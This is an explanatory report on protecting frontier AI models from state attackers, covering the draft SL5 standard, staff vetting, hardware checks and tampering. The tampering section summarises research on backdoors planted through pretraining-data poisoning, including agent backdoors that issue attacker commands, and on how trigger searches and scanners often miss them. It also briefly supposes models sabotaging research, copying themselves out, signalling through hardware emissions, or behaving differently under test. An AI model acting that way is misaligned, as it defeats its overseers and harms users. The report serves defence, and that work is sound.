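At a site abroad, the host government may be able to order the landlord to let a team in, and can keep the team there for as long as it likes. The TEE.fail attack requires this kind of access. Attested hardware therefore offers the least assurance where a developer has most reason to distrust the building's owner.

The developer could run the full model at fewer sites, send only smaller models abroad, or allow the model only on attested hardware. The entry for capacity loss on attested hardware comes from Asad and Grunseid's tests, and the other entries are based on rough reasoning.

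| Choice | Cost | Delay for customers | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Less choice of cheap power and spare capacity; some customers need their data kept in their own country | Longer for distant customers | The full model, but in fewer buildings |
| Smaller models abroad | An extra model to build and maintain; weaker answers | Short, unless the site forwards hard requests | Abroad, only the smaller model |
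| Attested hardware only | About 1 to 3% of serving capacity if well tuned; older machines become unusable | Slight if well tuned | The full model, to attackers with physical access or a new flaw |

Distance between a user and a data centre adds only a short delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between London and Sydney, about 17,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 0.17 seconds. Someone waiting ten seconds for a long written answer will hardly notice. The delay would be more annoying in a spoken conversation, and it would add at least 17 seconds to a task in which an AI agent goes back and forth 100 times.

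Reducing the number of sites can make a real difference to the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site has an independent 2% chance a year of losing the weights. With 20 sites, the chance that at least one loses them is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With five sites it is about 10%. The benefit is smaller if every site runs the same software, since one flaw could then let an attacker into all of them. Closing the worst-protected sites first increases the benefit.

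Sending a smaller model abroad limits the damage if it is stolen. The developer should test that model separately for dangerous abilities, because a small model trained on a large one's answers may be nearly as good at a particular task. Forwarding hard requests to the full model at home would improve the answers, but wouldn't suit a bank or hospital that can't send its data out of the country.

These measures work well together. Company A, whose chat model poses little danger to the public, could reasonably serve it from many clouds and require attested hardware everywhere, since the cost is low and the main threats are criminals and insiders. If tests later showed that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software, the company should move the full version to registered machines at a few sites in countries whose governments it trusts, and offer a smaller model elsewhere, although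 it would lose some sales. Company B doesn't face this choice because it can keep its model in one or two isolated clusters.

A developer that places accelerators abroad will also want to know if they are moved. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. But this depends on the same kind of secret key as attestation, and a thief who extracted the key could fake the location. Inspectors could instead visit the site, count the chips and install cameras, which requires the host's permission but no new technology.

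## Building and staffing a site to withstand a top state attacker

Company B can keep its research model in one or two isolated clusters, but it still has to design the buildings, buy equipment it can trust and decide who may enter. The most detailed public plan is the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. About 100 people do the group's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft has no official standing, though NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop, alongside RAND's work on SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

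The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, the top grade on RAND's scale of attackers, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. It is meant mainly for a developer like Company B, whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that the models themselves might try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site, but expect the defences against a state to cover much of that risk.

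Working under SL5 would be slow and expensive, so the Task Force isn't asking anyone to do it yet. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. The first version of the draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. The web edition that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026 is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262 controls for a much lower level. The SL5 draft is shorter only because it omits most of the ordinary measures that a secure site also needs.

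### The network

The protected work happens on the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An attacker therefore cannot use a stolen password remotely, and needs an insider, a break-in or something harmful hidden in a delivery. RAND's experts still gave an OC5 operation at least a 60% chance of getting into an isolated network, so the draft adds more barriers inside.

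The weight enclave is the most important. It contains the protected models and every system that has to read their weights, including those for training, inference and studying how the models work. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to an enclave elsewhere, because an attacker could use a fast link between enclaves to get the weights out quickly.

Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write or change programs there. An intruder who smuggles in a program can't run it without fooling the reviewers or stealing the signing key. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models doing research can run unreviewed code on confined machines with few privileges.

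The SL5 network can extend to other sites, such as an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link goes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, following an NSA rule for classified data. If one device has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the traffic. But the draft specifies only that the manufacturers be different, so both devices could contain the same chip or software library, which would reduce the benefit.

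Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even two devices are enough. They leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, and whether companies need the stronger encryption devices that the NSA certifies for the government and its contractors. Traffic from an enclave also has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted, whereas the US rules for secret intelligence require this only for unencrypted traffic.

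### The rooms

All equipment on the SL5 network, including researchers' screens, must be in what the draft calls Red Zones. These follow an applicable part of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that keeps sound in, and there are normally no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and sensors detect movement inside. Phones, other wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside.

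The least familiar requirement is shielding. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power draw varies slightly with the work it is doing. An attacker with sensitive instruments nearby can sometimes reconstruct secrets from either. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and conditioned power. Racks that process protected models in a weight enclave need a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) across most radio frequencies. This second layer also guards against the more speculative possibility that a model could send messages out by deliberately varying the hardware's emissions.

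Stealing a 2-terabyte file through stray signals would be very slow, but a common type of encryption key is only 32 bytes long. The main reason for shielding is that a thief with the right key may be able to read an encrypted copy of the weights from somewhere else. Soundproofing helps a lot to protect research ideas but does little to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let the choice of ICD 705 rules depend on what the company is protecting, and leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

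Builders of commercial data centres probably have little experience shielding equipment against stray signals. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against them. A shielded rack also needs openings for power and coolant, and engineers have to keep signals from leaking through those openings.

### The people

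Even a perfectly sealed room doesn't stop an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service. The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it has to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and each level adds to the one below:

| Level | Main checks and duties |
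|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Basic background checks, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems, special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving the company |

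The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 50 custodians and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state. There is then about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) that at least one of them does, but only a 0.01% chance that two picked at random both do. A state that has recruited two people will try to get them onto the same shift, so the company should rotate the pairs.

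Red Zones are stricter: at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Since the researchers' screens are in Red Zones too, this could be one of the most expensive rules in the draft. If 200 researchers worked in Red Zones and one escort could watch five of them, the company would need 40 escorts on every shift. The alternative is to clear most researchers to SenL-5, but then the highest level would no longer be a small group of custodians.

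Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may not be good enough. A company can check public records and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and a state that plants an employee will choose someone with a clean record. US state laws may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff, with those in California and Illinois among the strictest.

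The company can't simply apply for government clearances instead. According to RAND, a US agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for their official duties, but Company B's weights aren't classified. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart added that clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that the industry depends on many engineers who aren't US citizens and can't easily be replaced.

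Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. In the most modest arrangement, a company might send an agency a list of candidates for SenL-5, and the agency would reply only if it had a serious concern. This would be quick, but an innocent person could lose a job over an unexplained suspicion, so it would need some form of appeal.

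### The hardware

Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company tests a sample to see whether the chips block the host computer from accessing their memory, prove their identity correctly and reject unsigned firmware. It also uses X-rays and electrical tests to check critical parts for counterfeits and tampering. Its contracts require suppliers to hold their own suppliers to the same security requirements.

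Sampling works well against a flaw that every chip shares, but badly against an attacker who has altered only a few. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 were altered and the company thoroughly inspected 100, it would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. It would have to inspect about 2,060 for a 90% chance.

Tests at the loading dock also don't help much if someone altered the design at the factory, because a hidden function may do nothing until the attacker triggers it. Thiergart and colleagues want chip makers to protect against tampering during design and manufacture, and warn that a back door built into a chip could bypass every other mechanism. This slightly overstates the risk of theft, because a compromised chip inside an enclave would still have to get the weights past the cap on outbound data.

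IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components from China. The map seems worth having either way, since a company usually knows its direct suppliers but not who supplies them. Avoiding Chinese components would take longer. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other protections would have to make up for the risk.

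### One experiment, start to finish

Suppose a researcher at Company B suspects that a certain pattern of activity appears inside the protected model just before it makes a mistake, and wants to test this on 1,000 maths problems. In an ordinary laboratory, she could start within minutes.

Under the draft, she leaves her phone in a locker and goes through the double doors into a Red Zone. She is at SenL-4, so she has to wait for an escort. She had to request the maths problems in advance because they came from the internet, and the company isolates and screens all outside data before letting it in.

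She writes her program on the SL5 network and tries it on a smaller, less sensitive model. This needs no special review and goes about as fast as it would anywhere else.

The real test needs access to the protected model's internals, so it has to run in a weight enclave. She submits the program, which goes through automated tests and a review before the company signs it. Two people may also have to approve the run, depending on which operations the company considers sensitive.

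Her program has to do the analysis inside the enclave and send out only a short summary, because the raw record is too large to export. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, the record is 3.2 megabytes per token. At 1,000 tokens per problem, the whole test produces 3.2 terabytes, which would take about ten years to send out at 10 kilobytes a second.

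If a researcher sees a strange result in the summary and wants to look at the raw numbers, she needs a new program, which must go through another review. If each review takes three hours, she gets two attempts in an eight-hour day, compared with 24 in an ordinary laboratory where each attempt takes 20 minutes.

The company could make this easier by reviewing a general analysis tool once and then letting researchers change its settings freely, as long as the reviewers have checked what someone could extract by combining settings. Experiments that only need the model's answers are simpler still, because the draft allows systems elsewhere on the SL5 network to send requests to an enclave. Most of an automated researcher's experiments, such as training small test models, can also run outside the enclave.

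The burden therefore falls mainly on people who need to look inside the protected model, including safety researchers checking whether it can be trusted. Company B should probably give these researchers priority in the review queue.

### What it would cost in research time

The draft doesn't estimate how much SL5 would slow research, but a simple calculation shows when a slowdown would be worth accepting. If research goes 20% slower for a year, the company loses 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead, the slowdown is worth accepting if SL5 reduces the chance of a theft by at least 20 percentage points, because 20% of 12 months is also 2.4 months. A company with a four-month lead would need a reduction of 60 points. These figures leave out the harm a thief could do to everyone else.

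Security incidents also take time away from research. FAI points out that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. If each accelerator costs $2 an hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 for a day would cost $4.8 million. Before a training run begins, a company should decide who can order a stop and on what evidence.

The draft trades some security for research speed. In her talk, Thiergart said that the strict compartments typical of secret US programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that leading engineers wouldn't move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Remote offices on the SL5 network let engineers work elsewhere, but they depend on the long-distance links that may not withstand a state attacker.

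Training across several sites is the most serious conflict, and may be infeasible if large transfers between enclaves have to go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which sites exchange updates on disks once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage where the developer rewards good outputs. This might work because each site can spend much of the day generating attempts at problems on its own. It would work much less well for pre-training, because accelerators normally have to combine their results far more often.

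Company B could instead put everything in one very large facility, but it would have to guess how large. On Epoch AI's figures, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If this continues, the record will be about eleven times as high in two years. An enclave large enough for the current generation of models could be too small for the next by the time the shielding is built.

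### Lead times and money

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study that defined the security levels, thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" in funding (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). He doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings that any large AI site needs, so the figure is a poor guide to the extra cost of SL5.

The published timings are a little more useful:

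| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Putting RAND's SL3 controls in place | 6 to 12 months |
| Developing tamper resistance against states | 18 months to four years, according to leading firms |
| Adding security features to a new accelerator | Years, starting at the design stage |
| Preparing to be able to reach SL5 | Until 2028 or 2029, if work starts now |
| Switching SL5 on after that | Six months |

The SL5 dates are the Task Force's goals, and nobody has yet shown that a developer can meet them. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need investments "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. By May 2025, Thiergart thought the effort was probably about three years late.

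Being able to switch SL5 on later costs less than working under it all the time, but a company still has to pay for the rooms and hardware, and keep enough staff vetted, before it knows whether it will need SL5. This is because it can't build a Red Zone or vet hundreds of people from scratch in six months.

Because switching on SL5 takes six months, Company B also has to decide on the basis of a forecast, ideally at least six months before training produces a checkpoint worth stealing. If it waits until tests on a finished model show that the model can do most of the company's research, a thief has half a year to take the weights while the defences are still incomplete. Relying on a forecast means the company will sometimes accept the slowdown for a model that turns out not to need SL5.

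### Can a system in daily use be state-proof?

Some of RAND's experts think no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and there is a good argument for their view. A model in daily use can't be completely sealed off, because new code and data have to go in, results have to come out, and technicians have to replace broken parts. An OC5 team of a thousand skilled people can spend several years studying each of these routines and waiting for somebody to take a shortcut.

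Thiergart claims only that developers can make attacks "a lot more expensive", not that they can defend perfectly. Expense alone isn't much protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL5 cuts a $1 billion operation's chance of success from 60% to 10%. A state that keeps trying would then expect to pay $10 billion for a successful theft instead of $1.7 billion, and would still do so if it thought the model was worth $100 billion.

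Time and skilled people are harder for a state to replace than money. Even a large intelligence service has few teams of this quality, and each failed attempt may expose an agent or a secret software flaw that took years to obtain. A theft that takes three years instead of one also yields an older model. Delaying an attacker is therefore enough if Company B needs to keep a model safe for a year or two while it is ahead, but not if the weights would remain catastrophic in the wrong hands for decades. SL5 should also keep out states that can't mount an OC5 operation.

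RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about SL5 than the 2024 study, at least for sites that only run finished models. It proposes dividing the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technology, but it also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is based on evidence about the individual technologies rather than a complete site that has survived an attack.

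The design also supports part of the sceptics' argument, because its security depends on restrictions that rule out a lot of ordinary use. Connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people can go in. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that it is unsuitable for many other purposes. Company B could run its research model there, but would still have to train the next one elsewhere.

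### A national sprint

Nevo thinks companies won't build all this by themselves, partly because they compete with each other. He proposes a two-to-three-year US government programme, led by the White House, to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. Like the Task Force, he wants to develop the tools first and leave the decision to use them until later.

First, a study would look at whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then set up small pilot sites that can run models but not pre-train them. After that, the government would build full-scale SL5 facilities with private partners. The government would own the facilities and the partners would help run them, much like the arrangement at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

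Other parts of the programme address gaps in the SL5 draft. Government agencies would develop a screening process for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The agencies would also release some of the government's anti-tamper technology, which they have been reluctant to share. The defence research agency DARPA would work on tools that rewrite insecure software or prove that it behaves correctly. These tools could be very important, since Nevo notes that a leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines, far too many for people to check by hand.

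The pilot sites are the most convincing part of the proposal because they would cost much less than full-scale facilities, and RAND's later work suggests the technology exists. Nevo also wants them to serve as emergency shelters for models found after training to be dangerous or strategically important. Company B could move its model to a pilot site while it completed the six-month switch to SL5. The company would still have had to protect the model during training, and the site would need enough accelerators to make the model useful.

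The case for full-scale government sites is weaker. They would take longest to build, so they run the greatest risk of being too small when they open, and a developer might not want to train its most valuable model in a building it doesn't own. Thiergart has suggested that the government instead offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level. Companies would keep ownership of their sites and choose their own designs, but this would help only if someone could reliably check that they had reached the required level.

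A developer that trains its models at a government-owned site is better protected from foreign states but more exposed to its own government, which controls physical access. The contract would have to specify who can order access to the weights, and who outside the agency running the site would be told.

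## Guarding against tampering and shutdown

A state that breaks into a developer's cluster may gain more by tampering with the model or shutting the cluster down than by stealing the weights, which it would need a large data centre to run. Secretly changing the model requires no such data centre and can affect everyone who uses it. For example, a state could make Company B's research model write subtly flawed code for its successor. If the state only wants to hold a rival back, shutting down the cluster for a month may be enough.

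The defences against theft only partly protect against tampering and shutdown. A bandwidth cap doesn't stop an intruder from changing a file in place or retraining the model on the developer's own accelerators, because neither requires sending much data out. Encryption keeps a file secret but doesn't by itself prove that nobody has changed or replaced it. Isolation, vetting and signed code help more, because they make it harder to get in. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list integrity (nobody has altered the model) and availability (it keeps running) as goals of SL5 alongside secrecy. The experts and leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority in AI security, though they didn't rank sabotage separately.

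### How little poisoned data it takes

The first opportunity to tamper comes before training starts. Much pre-training data comes from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents designed to teach a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. This is called data poisoning. The backdoor appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents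 weren't enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

A state would probably want to plant something more useful than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data in some complex way. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

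Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models on it from scratch, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The table shows how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at a task.

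| Weights in the model | Trigger that can occur in ordinary work | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. An agent that issued the command in 8% of attempts at every task would also score about 93%. But a popular agent handles far more than 32 tasks, so the backdoor can be useful to an attacker even with a low success rate.

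The amount of poison, about half a million documents, is a more serious limitation. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of tasks in the largest model. That figure comes from a single training run, and the trigger worked on only 0.8% of tasks in a run with 20 times as much poison, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

It isn't clear whether frontier models would be more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for a different effect, a planted preference for one company over its competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. All of these models are far smaller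 than frontier models, so neither trend reliably predicts how vulnerable frontier models would be.

### Screening incoming data

The filtering that developers already apply to web data also removes most poison. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages, then ran the pages through an open dataset's cleaning steps. About 4% of the comments survived. An attacker would therefore have to plant about 25 times as many comments as without filtering, which is feasible with automated tools. Frontier developers may have better filters. Having a model rewrite the text before training removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

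For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to arrive in a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automated detectors would check the data there, and people would review what the detectors flag, or a sample of it if there is too much. Only data that passes could move on. The company would also record which detector version checked which data, so it can recheck the data when detectors improve.

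The developer should also keep provenance records, which show where and when it obtained each document. If a source turns out to be malicious, the developer can then find everything that came from it. But even a reputable website can carry a malicious comment from a stranger, so a document's source doesn't prove that it is safe. If a model has already trained on poisoned data, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again.

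Detection is the weakest part. According to the draft, it "remains an open research problem", and the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and needs 250 to get through, a filter has to catch more than 95% of them without discarding too much good text. Human review doesn't scale well either. If the detectors flag one in every thousand of 10 billion documents, and each flagged document takes a minute to read, one person would need about 83 years of full-time work to review them.

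Later training stages use much less data, so developers can check it more closely. They still need to, because Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate.

### Looking for a backdoor in a trained model

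Some poison may get through, so the developer also has to examine the model. Ordinary capability tests are little help. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Repeated safety evaluations can catch a clumsy change and show when in training it appeared, but they can miss a behaviour whose trigger isn't in the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may not reflect how a model behaves with customers.

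In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding backdoors. They made about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger. One method was to try about 24,000 candidate triggers and rank them by how often each set off the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. Search methods that work well for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, never found the real trigger.

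An auditor would probably do worse in practice, because Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger in the list of candidates. A trigger can also be a pair of tokens, a whole sentence or a topic, and the same 24,000 tokens can form 576 million pairs. In one model, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also set off the behaviour, so the ranking was uninformative.

They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert an auditor. Some also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower on a truthfulness test than clean versions of the same model, but an outside auditor may not have a clean version for comparison.

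Microsoft has built a scanner for open-weight models that looks for three signs of a backdoor and, according to The Hacker News (2026), rarely raises false alarms. It relies partly on poisoned models revealing traces of their trigger when they write freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for such traces in a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it. The trigger was a topic and a tone, so the scanner may work better on triggers that are fixed phrases. Microsoft doesn't present scanning as sufficient, and its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls for protecting a model's integrity from development through deployment.

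Analysis is easier once the developer knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which internal signals identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those signals didn't necessarily control the hidden behaviour, but switching off certain other signals suppressed it. These techniques could be very useful for investigating an incident, but developers would still need a way to find unknown triggers.

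Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent has to issue a command before it can harm the user's computer. The operator can confine the agent, allow only approved commands and have a person confirm risky ones. This works less well when the agent's job is writing software, because a hidden flaw in a long program is much harder to spot than a suspicious command.

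### Code, checkpoints and released models

An intruder inside the training cluster can change the training code directly. Requiring code to be signed and approved by two people makes this harder, but a signature only shows who approved the code, not that it is harmless. A small change that makes training slightly less effective can look like an honest mistake.

The company can also repeat short stretches of training on separate machines, with a trusted copy of the code, and compare the results. If an attacker has tampered with ten of a run's 1,000 stretches and the company repeats 50 at random, the company has about a 40% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. This takes 5% more computing. Accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order, so the results may differ slightly even without tampering, and a very small change by an attacker could pass as noise.

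The standard way to detect tampering with a checkpoint is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The training system computes the hash when it saves a checkpoint, signs it, and stores it on a separate machine that never overwrites old records. Before anyone uses the checkpoint, software computes the hash again and compares the two. There is little reason to skip this check, since reading a 2-terabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, or less if several machines share the work.

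A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the system signed it. It doesn't reveal data poisoning from earlier training, or a change by someone who also controls the signing key. An attacker could also restore an older checkpoint that has a valid signature and a known flaw. The signed record should therefore include a version number, and the software should refuse versions that the developer has withdrawn.

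The same method protects the model at a serving site, where an attacker might replace the weights with an altered copy. Two people approve each release, and the serving program checks the weights against the signed hash before loading them. On attested hardware, the developer can confirm remotely that the site is running the approved program. If an operator converts the weights to fewer bits for a particular chip, the hash changes, so the developer has to test and sign each converted version.

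The developer can also send the same test questions to every site and compare the answers. This might reveal that a site is running a cheaper model, but probably not that its copy of the original has a backdoor. The filters and hidden instructions around the model need the same protection as the weights, because changing them can alter the model's answers just as effectively. All of these checks are reliable only if the hardware that runs them contains no malicious implant.

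### Power, cooling and building controls

An attacker can stop a cluster without access to the model weights, for example by shutting down its cooling. If the chillers stopped in a 100-megawatt hall whose cooling system held 1,000 tonnes of water, the water would warm by 10°C in seven minutes. Servers normally slow down or switch off before they are damaged, but either would interrupt a training run.

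A fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon in September 2025 shows how a local failure can stop a whole site. It started in lithium-ion batteries that workers were moving and destroyed 96 systems. The fire also knocked out the cooling, so officials switched off the rest, leaving 647 systems out of action by the first official count. The government also lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because the storage service that held them had no backup elsewhere.

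This was an accident, so it isn't evidence that someone could cause the same damage over a network. The site also ran government services, which people need every day, whereas a training run can be paused and resumed from a checkpoint. But an AI cluster depends on shared cooling at least as much, and moving its work is harder because few other sites have tens of thousands of spare accelerators. The lesson about backups applies to AI developers too, who should keep recent checkpoints in a second building. Those checkpoints should be encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere, because each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

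The operator should keep the building controls off the corporate network and make maintenance companies connect through a monitored gateway. The cluster's software may need to read temperatures and power levels but rarely needs to send commands back, and a one-way link can block those commands. Independent safety switches help because an intruder can't override them through software. Staff should also practise running the cooling by hand, although at a very large site they may manage this only briefly.

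Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far separate secure areas can share power, cooling and fire suppression. Separate equipment limits the damage from one failure but costs more and takes up space. Their draft also repeats NIST's advice to consider the risk of requiring two people to approve an action when safety depends on an immediate response. Two people should therefore have to approve a routine command to cut power to a hall, but anyone should be able to press the emergency stop.

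### Control systems and floods of requests

Cloud operators start, stop and delete machines through central control software. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to cancel a training run, delete its checkpoints and lock out the staff who could restore them. The operator can limit the damage by giving each site its own administrator accounts, delaying deletions for a few days and keeping one backup offline. Low-level software also needs protection. NIST warns that altered startup firmware can permanently disable equipment.

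Some defences against theft make it easier for an attacker to shut the service down. If serving machines have to renew their permission with a key server and erase the weights when they can't, an attacker who disables the key server can stop the service everywhere. Backup key servers help, as does a grace period of perhaps a day, although the grace period also gives a thief who has seized a machine an extra day before the weights are erased. An intruder could also use up a strict cap on outbound data by sending junk, leaving no room for researchers' results. Thiergart and colleagues mention a similar problem with encryption devices that cut the connection when they fail, and leave open how to provide backups for them.

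Public services also face denial-of-service attacks, in which someone sends more requests than the service can handle. Language models are especially vulnerable because a short request can trigger a long answer that takes a lot of computing power. Limits on each account, traffic filters and spare capacity help, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can look much like a sudden rush of new customers. A flood of requests can't reach an isolated training cluster directly, but on a shared campus the operator should prevent the public service from automatically taking over training accelerators when it gets busy.

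### The cost of a lost week

For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed $2 an hour each, a week's stoppage wastes

100,000 × 168 hours × $2 = $33.6 million.

The cost rises if the company also has to repeat work because its latest checkpoints are missing or untrustworthy:

| What happens | Hours lost per accelerator | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-week stoppage, last good checkpoint one hour old | 169 | $33.8 million |
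| One-week stoppage, last good checkpoint two weeks old | 504 | $100.8 million |
| No stoppage, but a 90-day run has to start again because of tampering | 2,160 | $432 million |

At $4 an hour, all of these costs would double. These estimates exclude lost sales, idle staff and damaged equipment. If an attack destroyed all the accelerators, the replacement chips alone would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, and the company might wait months for them. A week's delay would also use up about 6% of a four-month lead over competitors.

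Tampering is the most expensive attack because it can go unnoticed for a long time. Staff notice within minutes that a cluster has stopped, but they might discover a poisoned dataset or altered training code only after the run has finished. With daily backups in another building, the company would have to repeat only about a day of work after a stoppage. To recover from tampering, it also has to keep older checkpoints and know which of them it can still trust.

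## Checking whether a developer is secure enough

Most people who depend on a frontier developer's security can't inspect it. A customer, an insurer or a minister may see a published policy, perhaps an audit certificate, and occasionally news of an incident. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others, and it helps to check them in a fixed order.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The first step in checking a developer's security is to identify the attacker it says it can stop. Nobody can check a claim to have "industry-leading" security. A claim to stop an OC3 operation is much more useful, because anyone can look up the resources RAND assumes such an attacker has.

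The next step is to check for exclusions, which may be in a footnote or an appendix. A developer that claims to stop criminals but excludes insiders is promising much less than it first appears to, as is one whose claim covers its own offices but not the data centres it rents. Unless the developer states which attackers it aims to stop and what it excludes, it is hard to tell what any later evidence shows.

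Independent intrusion tests come next, because they show whether the defences work together. A failed break-in is stronger evidence of security when a more capable team attempted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer thinks a developer's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. A large, skilled team would get through weak defences 80% of the time and strong ones 10%. If that team fails, the chance that the defences are weak drops from 50% to 18%. A small team with two weeks might get through weak defences 30% of the time and strong ones 5%, so its failure would lower the chance only to 42%. The buyer should therefore ask how many people took part, how long they had, what access they started with and whether anything was off limits.

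Audit findings are weaker evidence of security than intrusion tests. An auditor can establish that a control exists and that staff use it, which matters a lot for routine tasks such as removing old accounts. But a company can pass an audit against a standard that was never meant to stop its likely attackers, so the findings and the dates of the repairs are more useful than the certificate.

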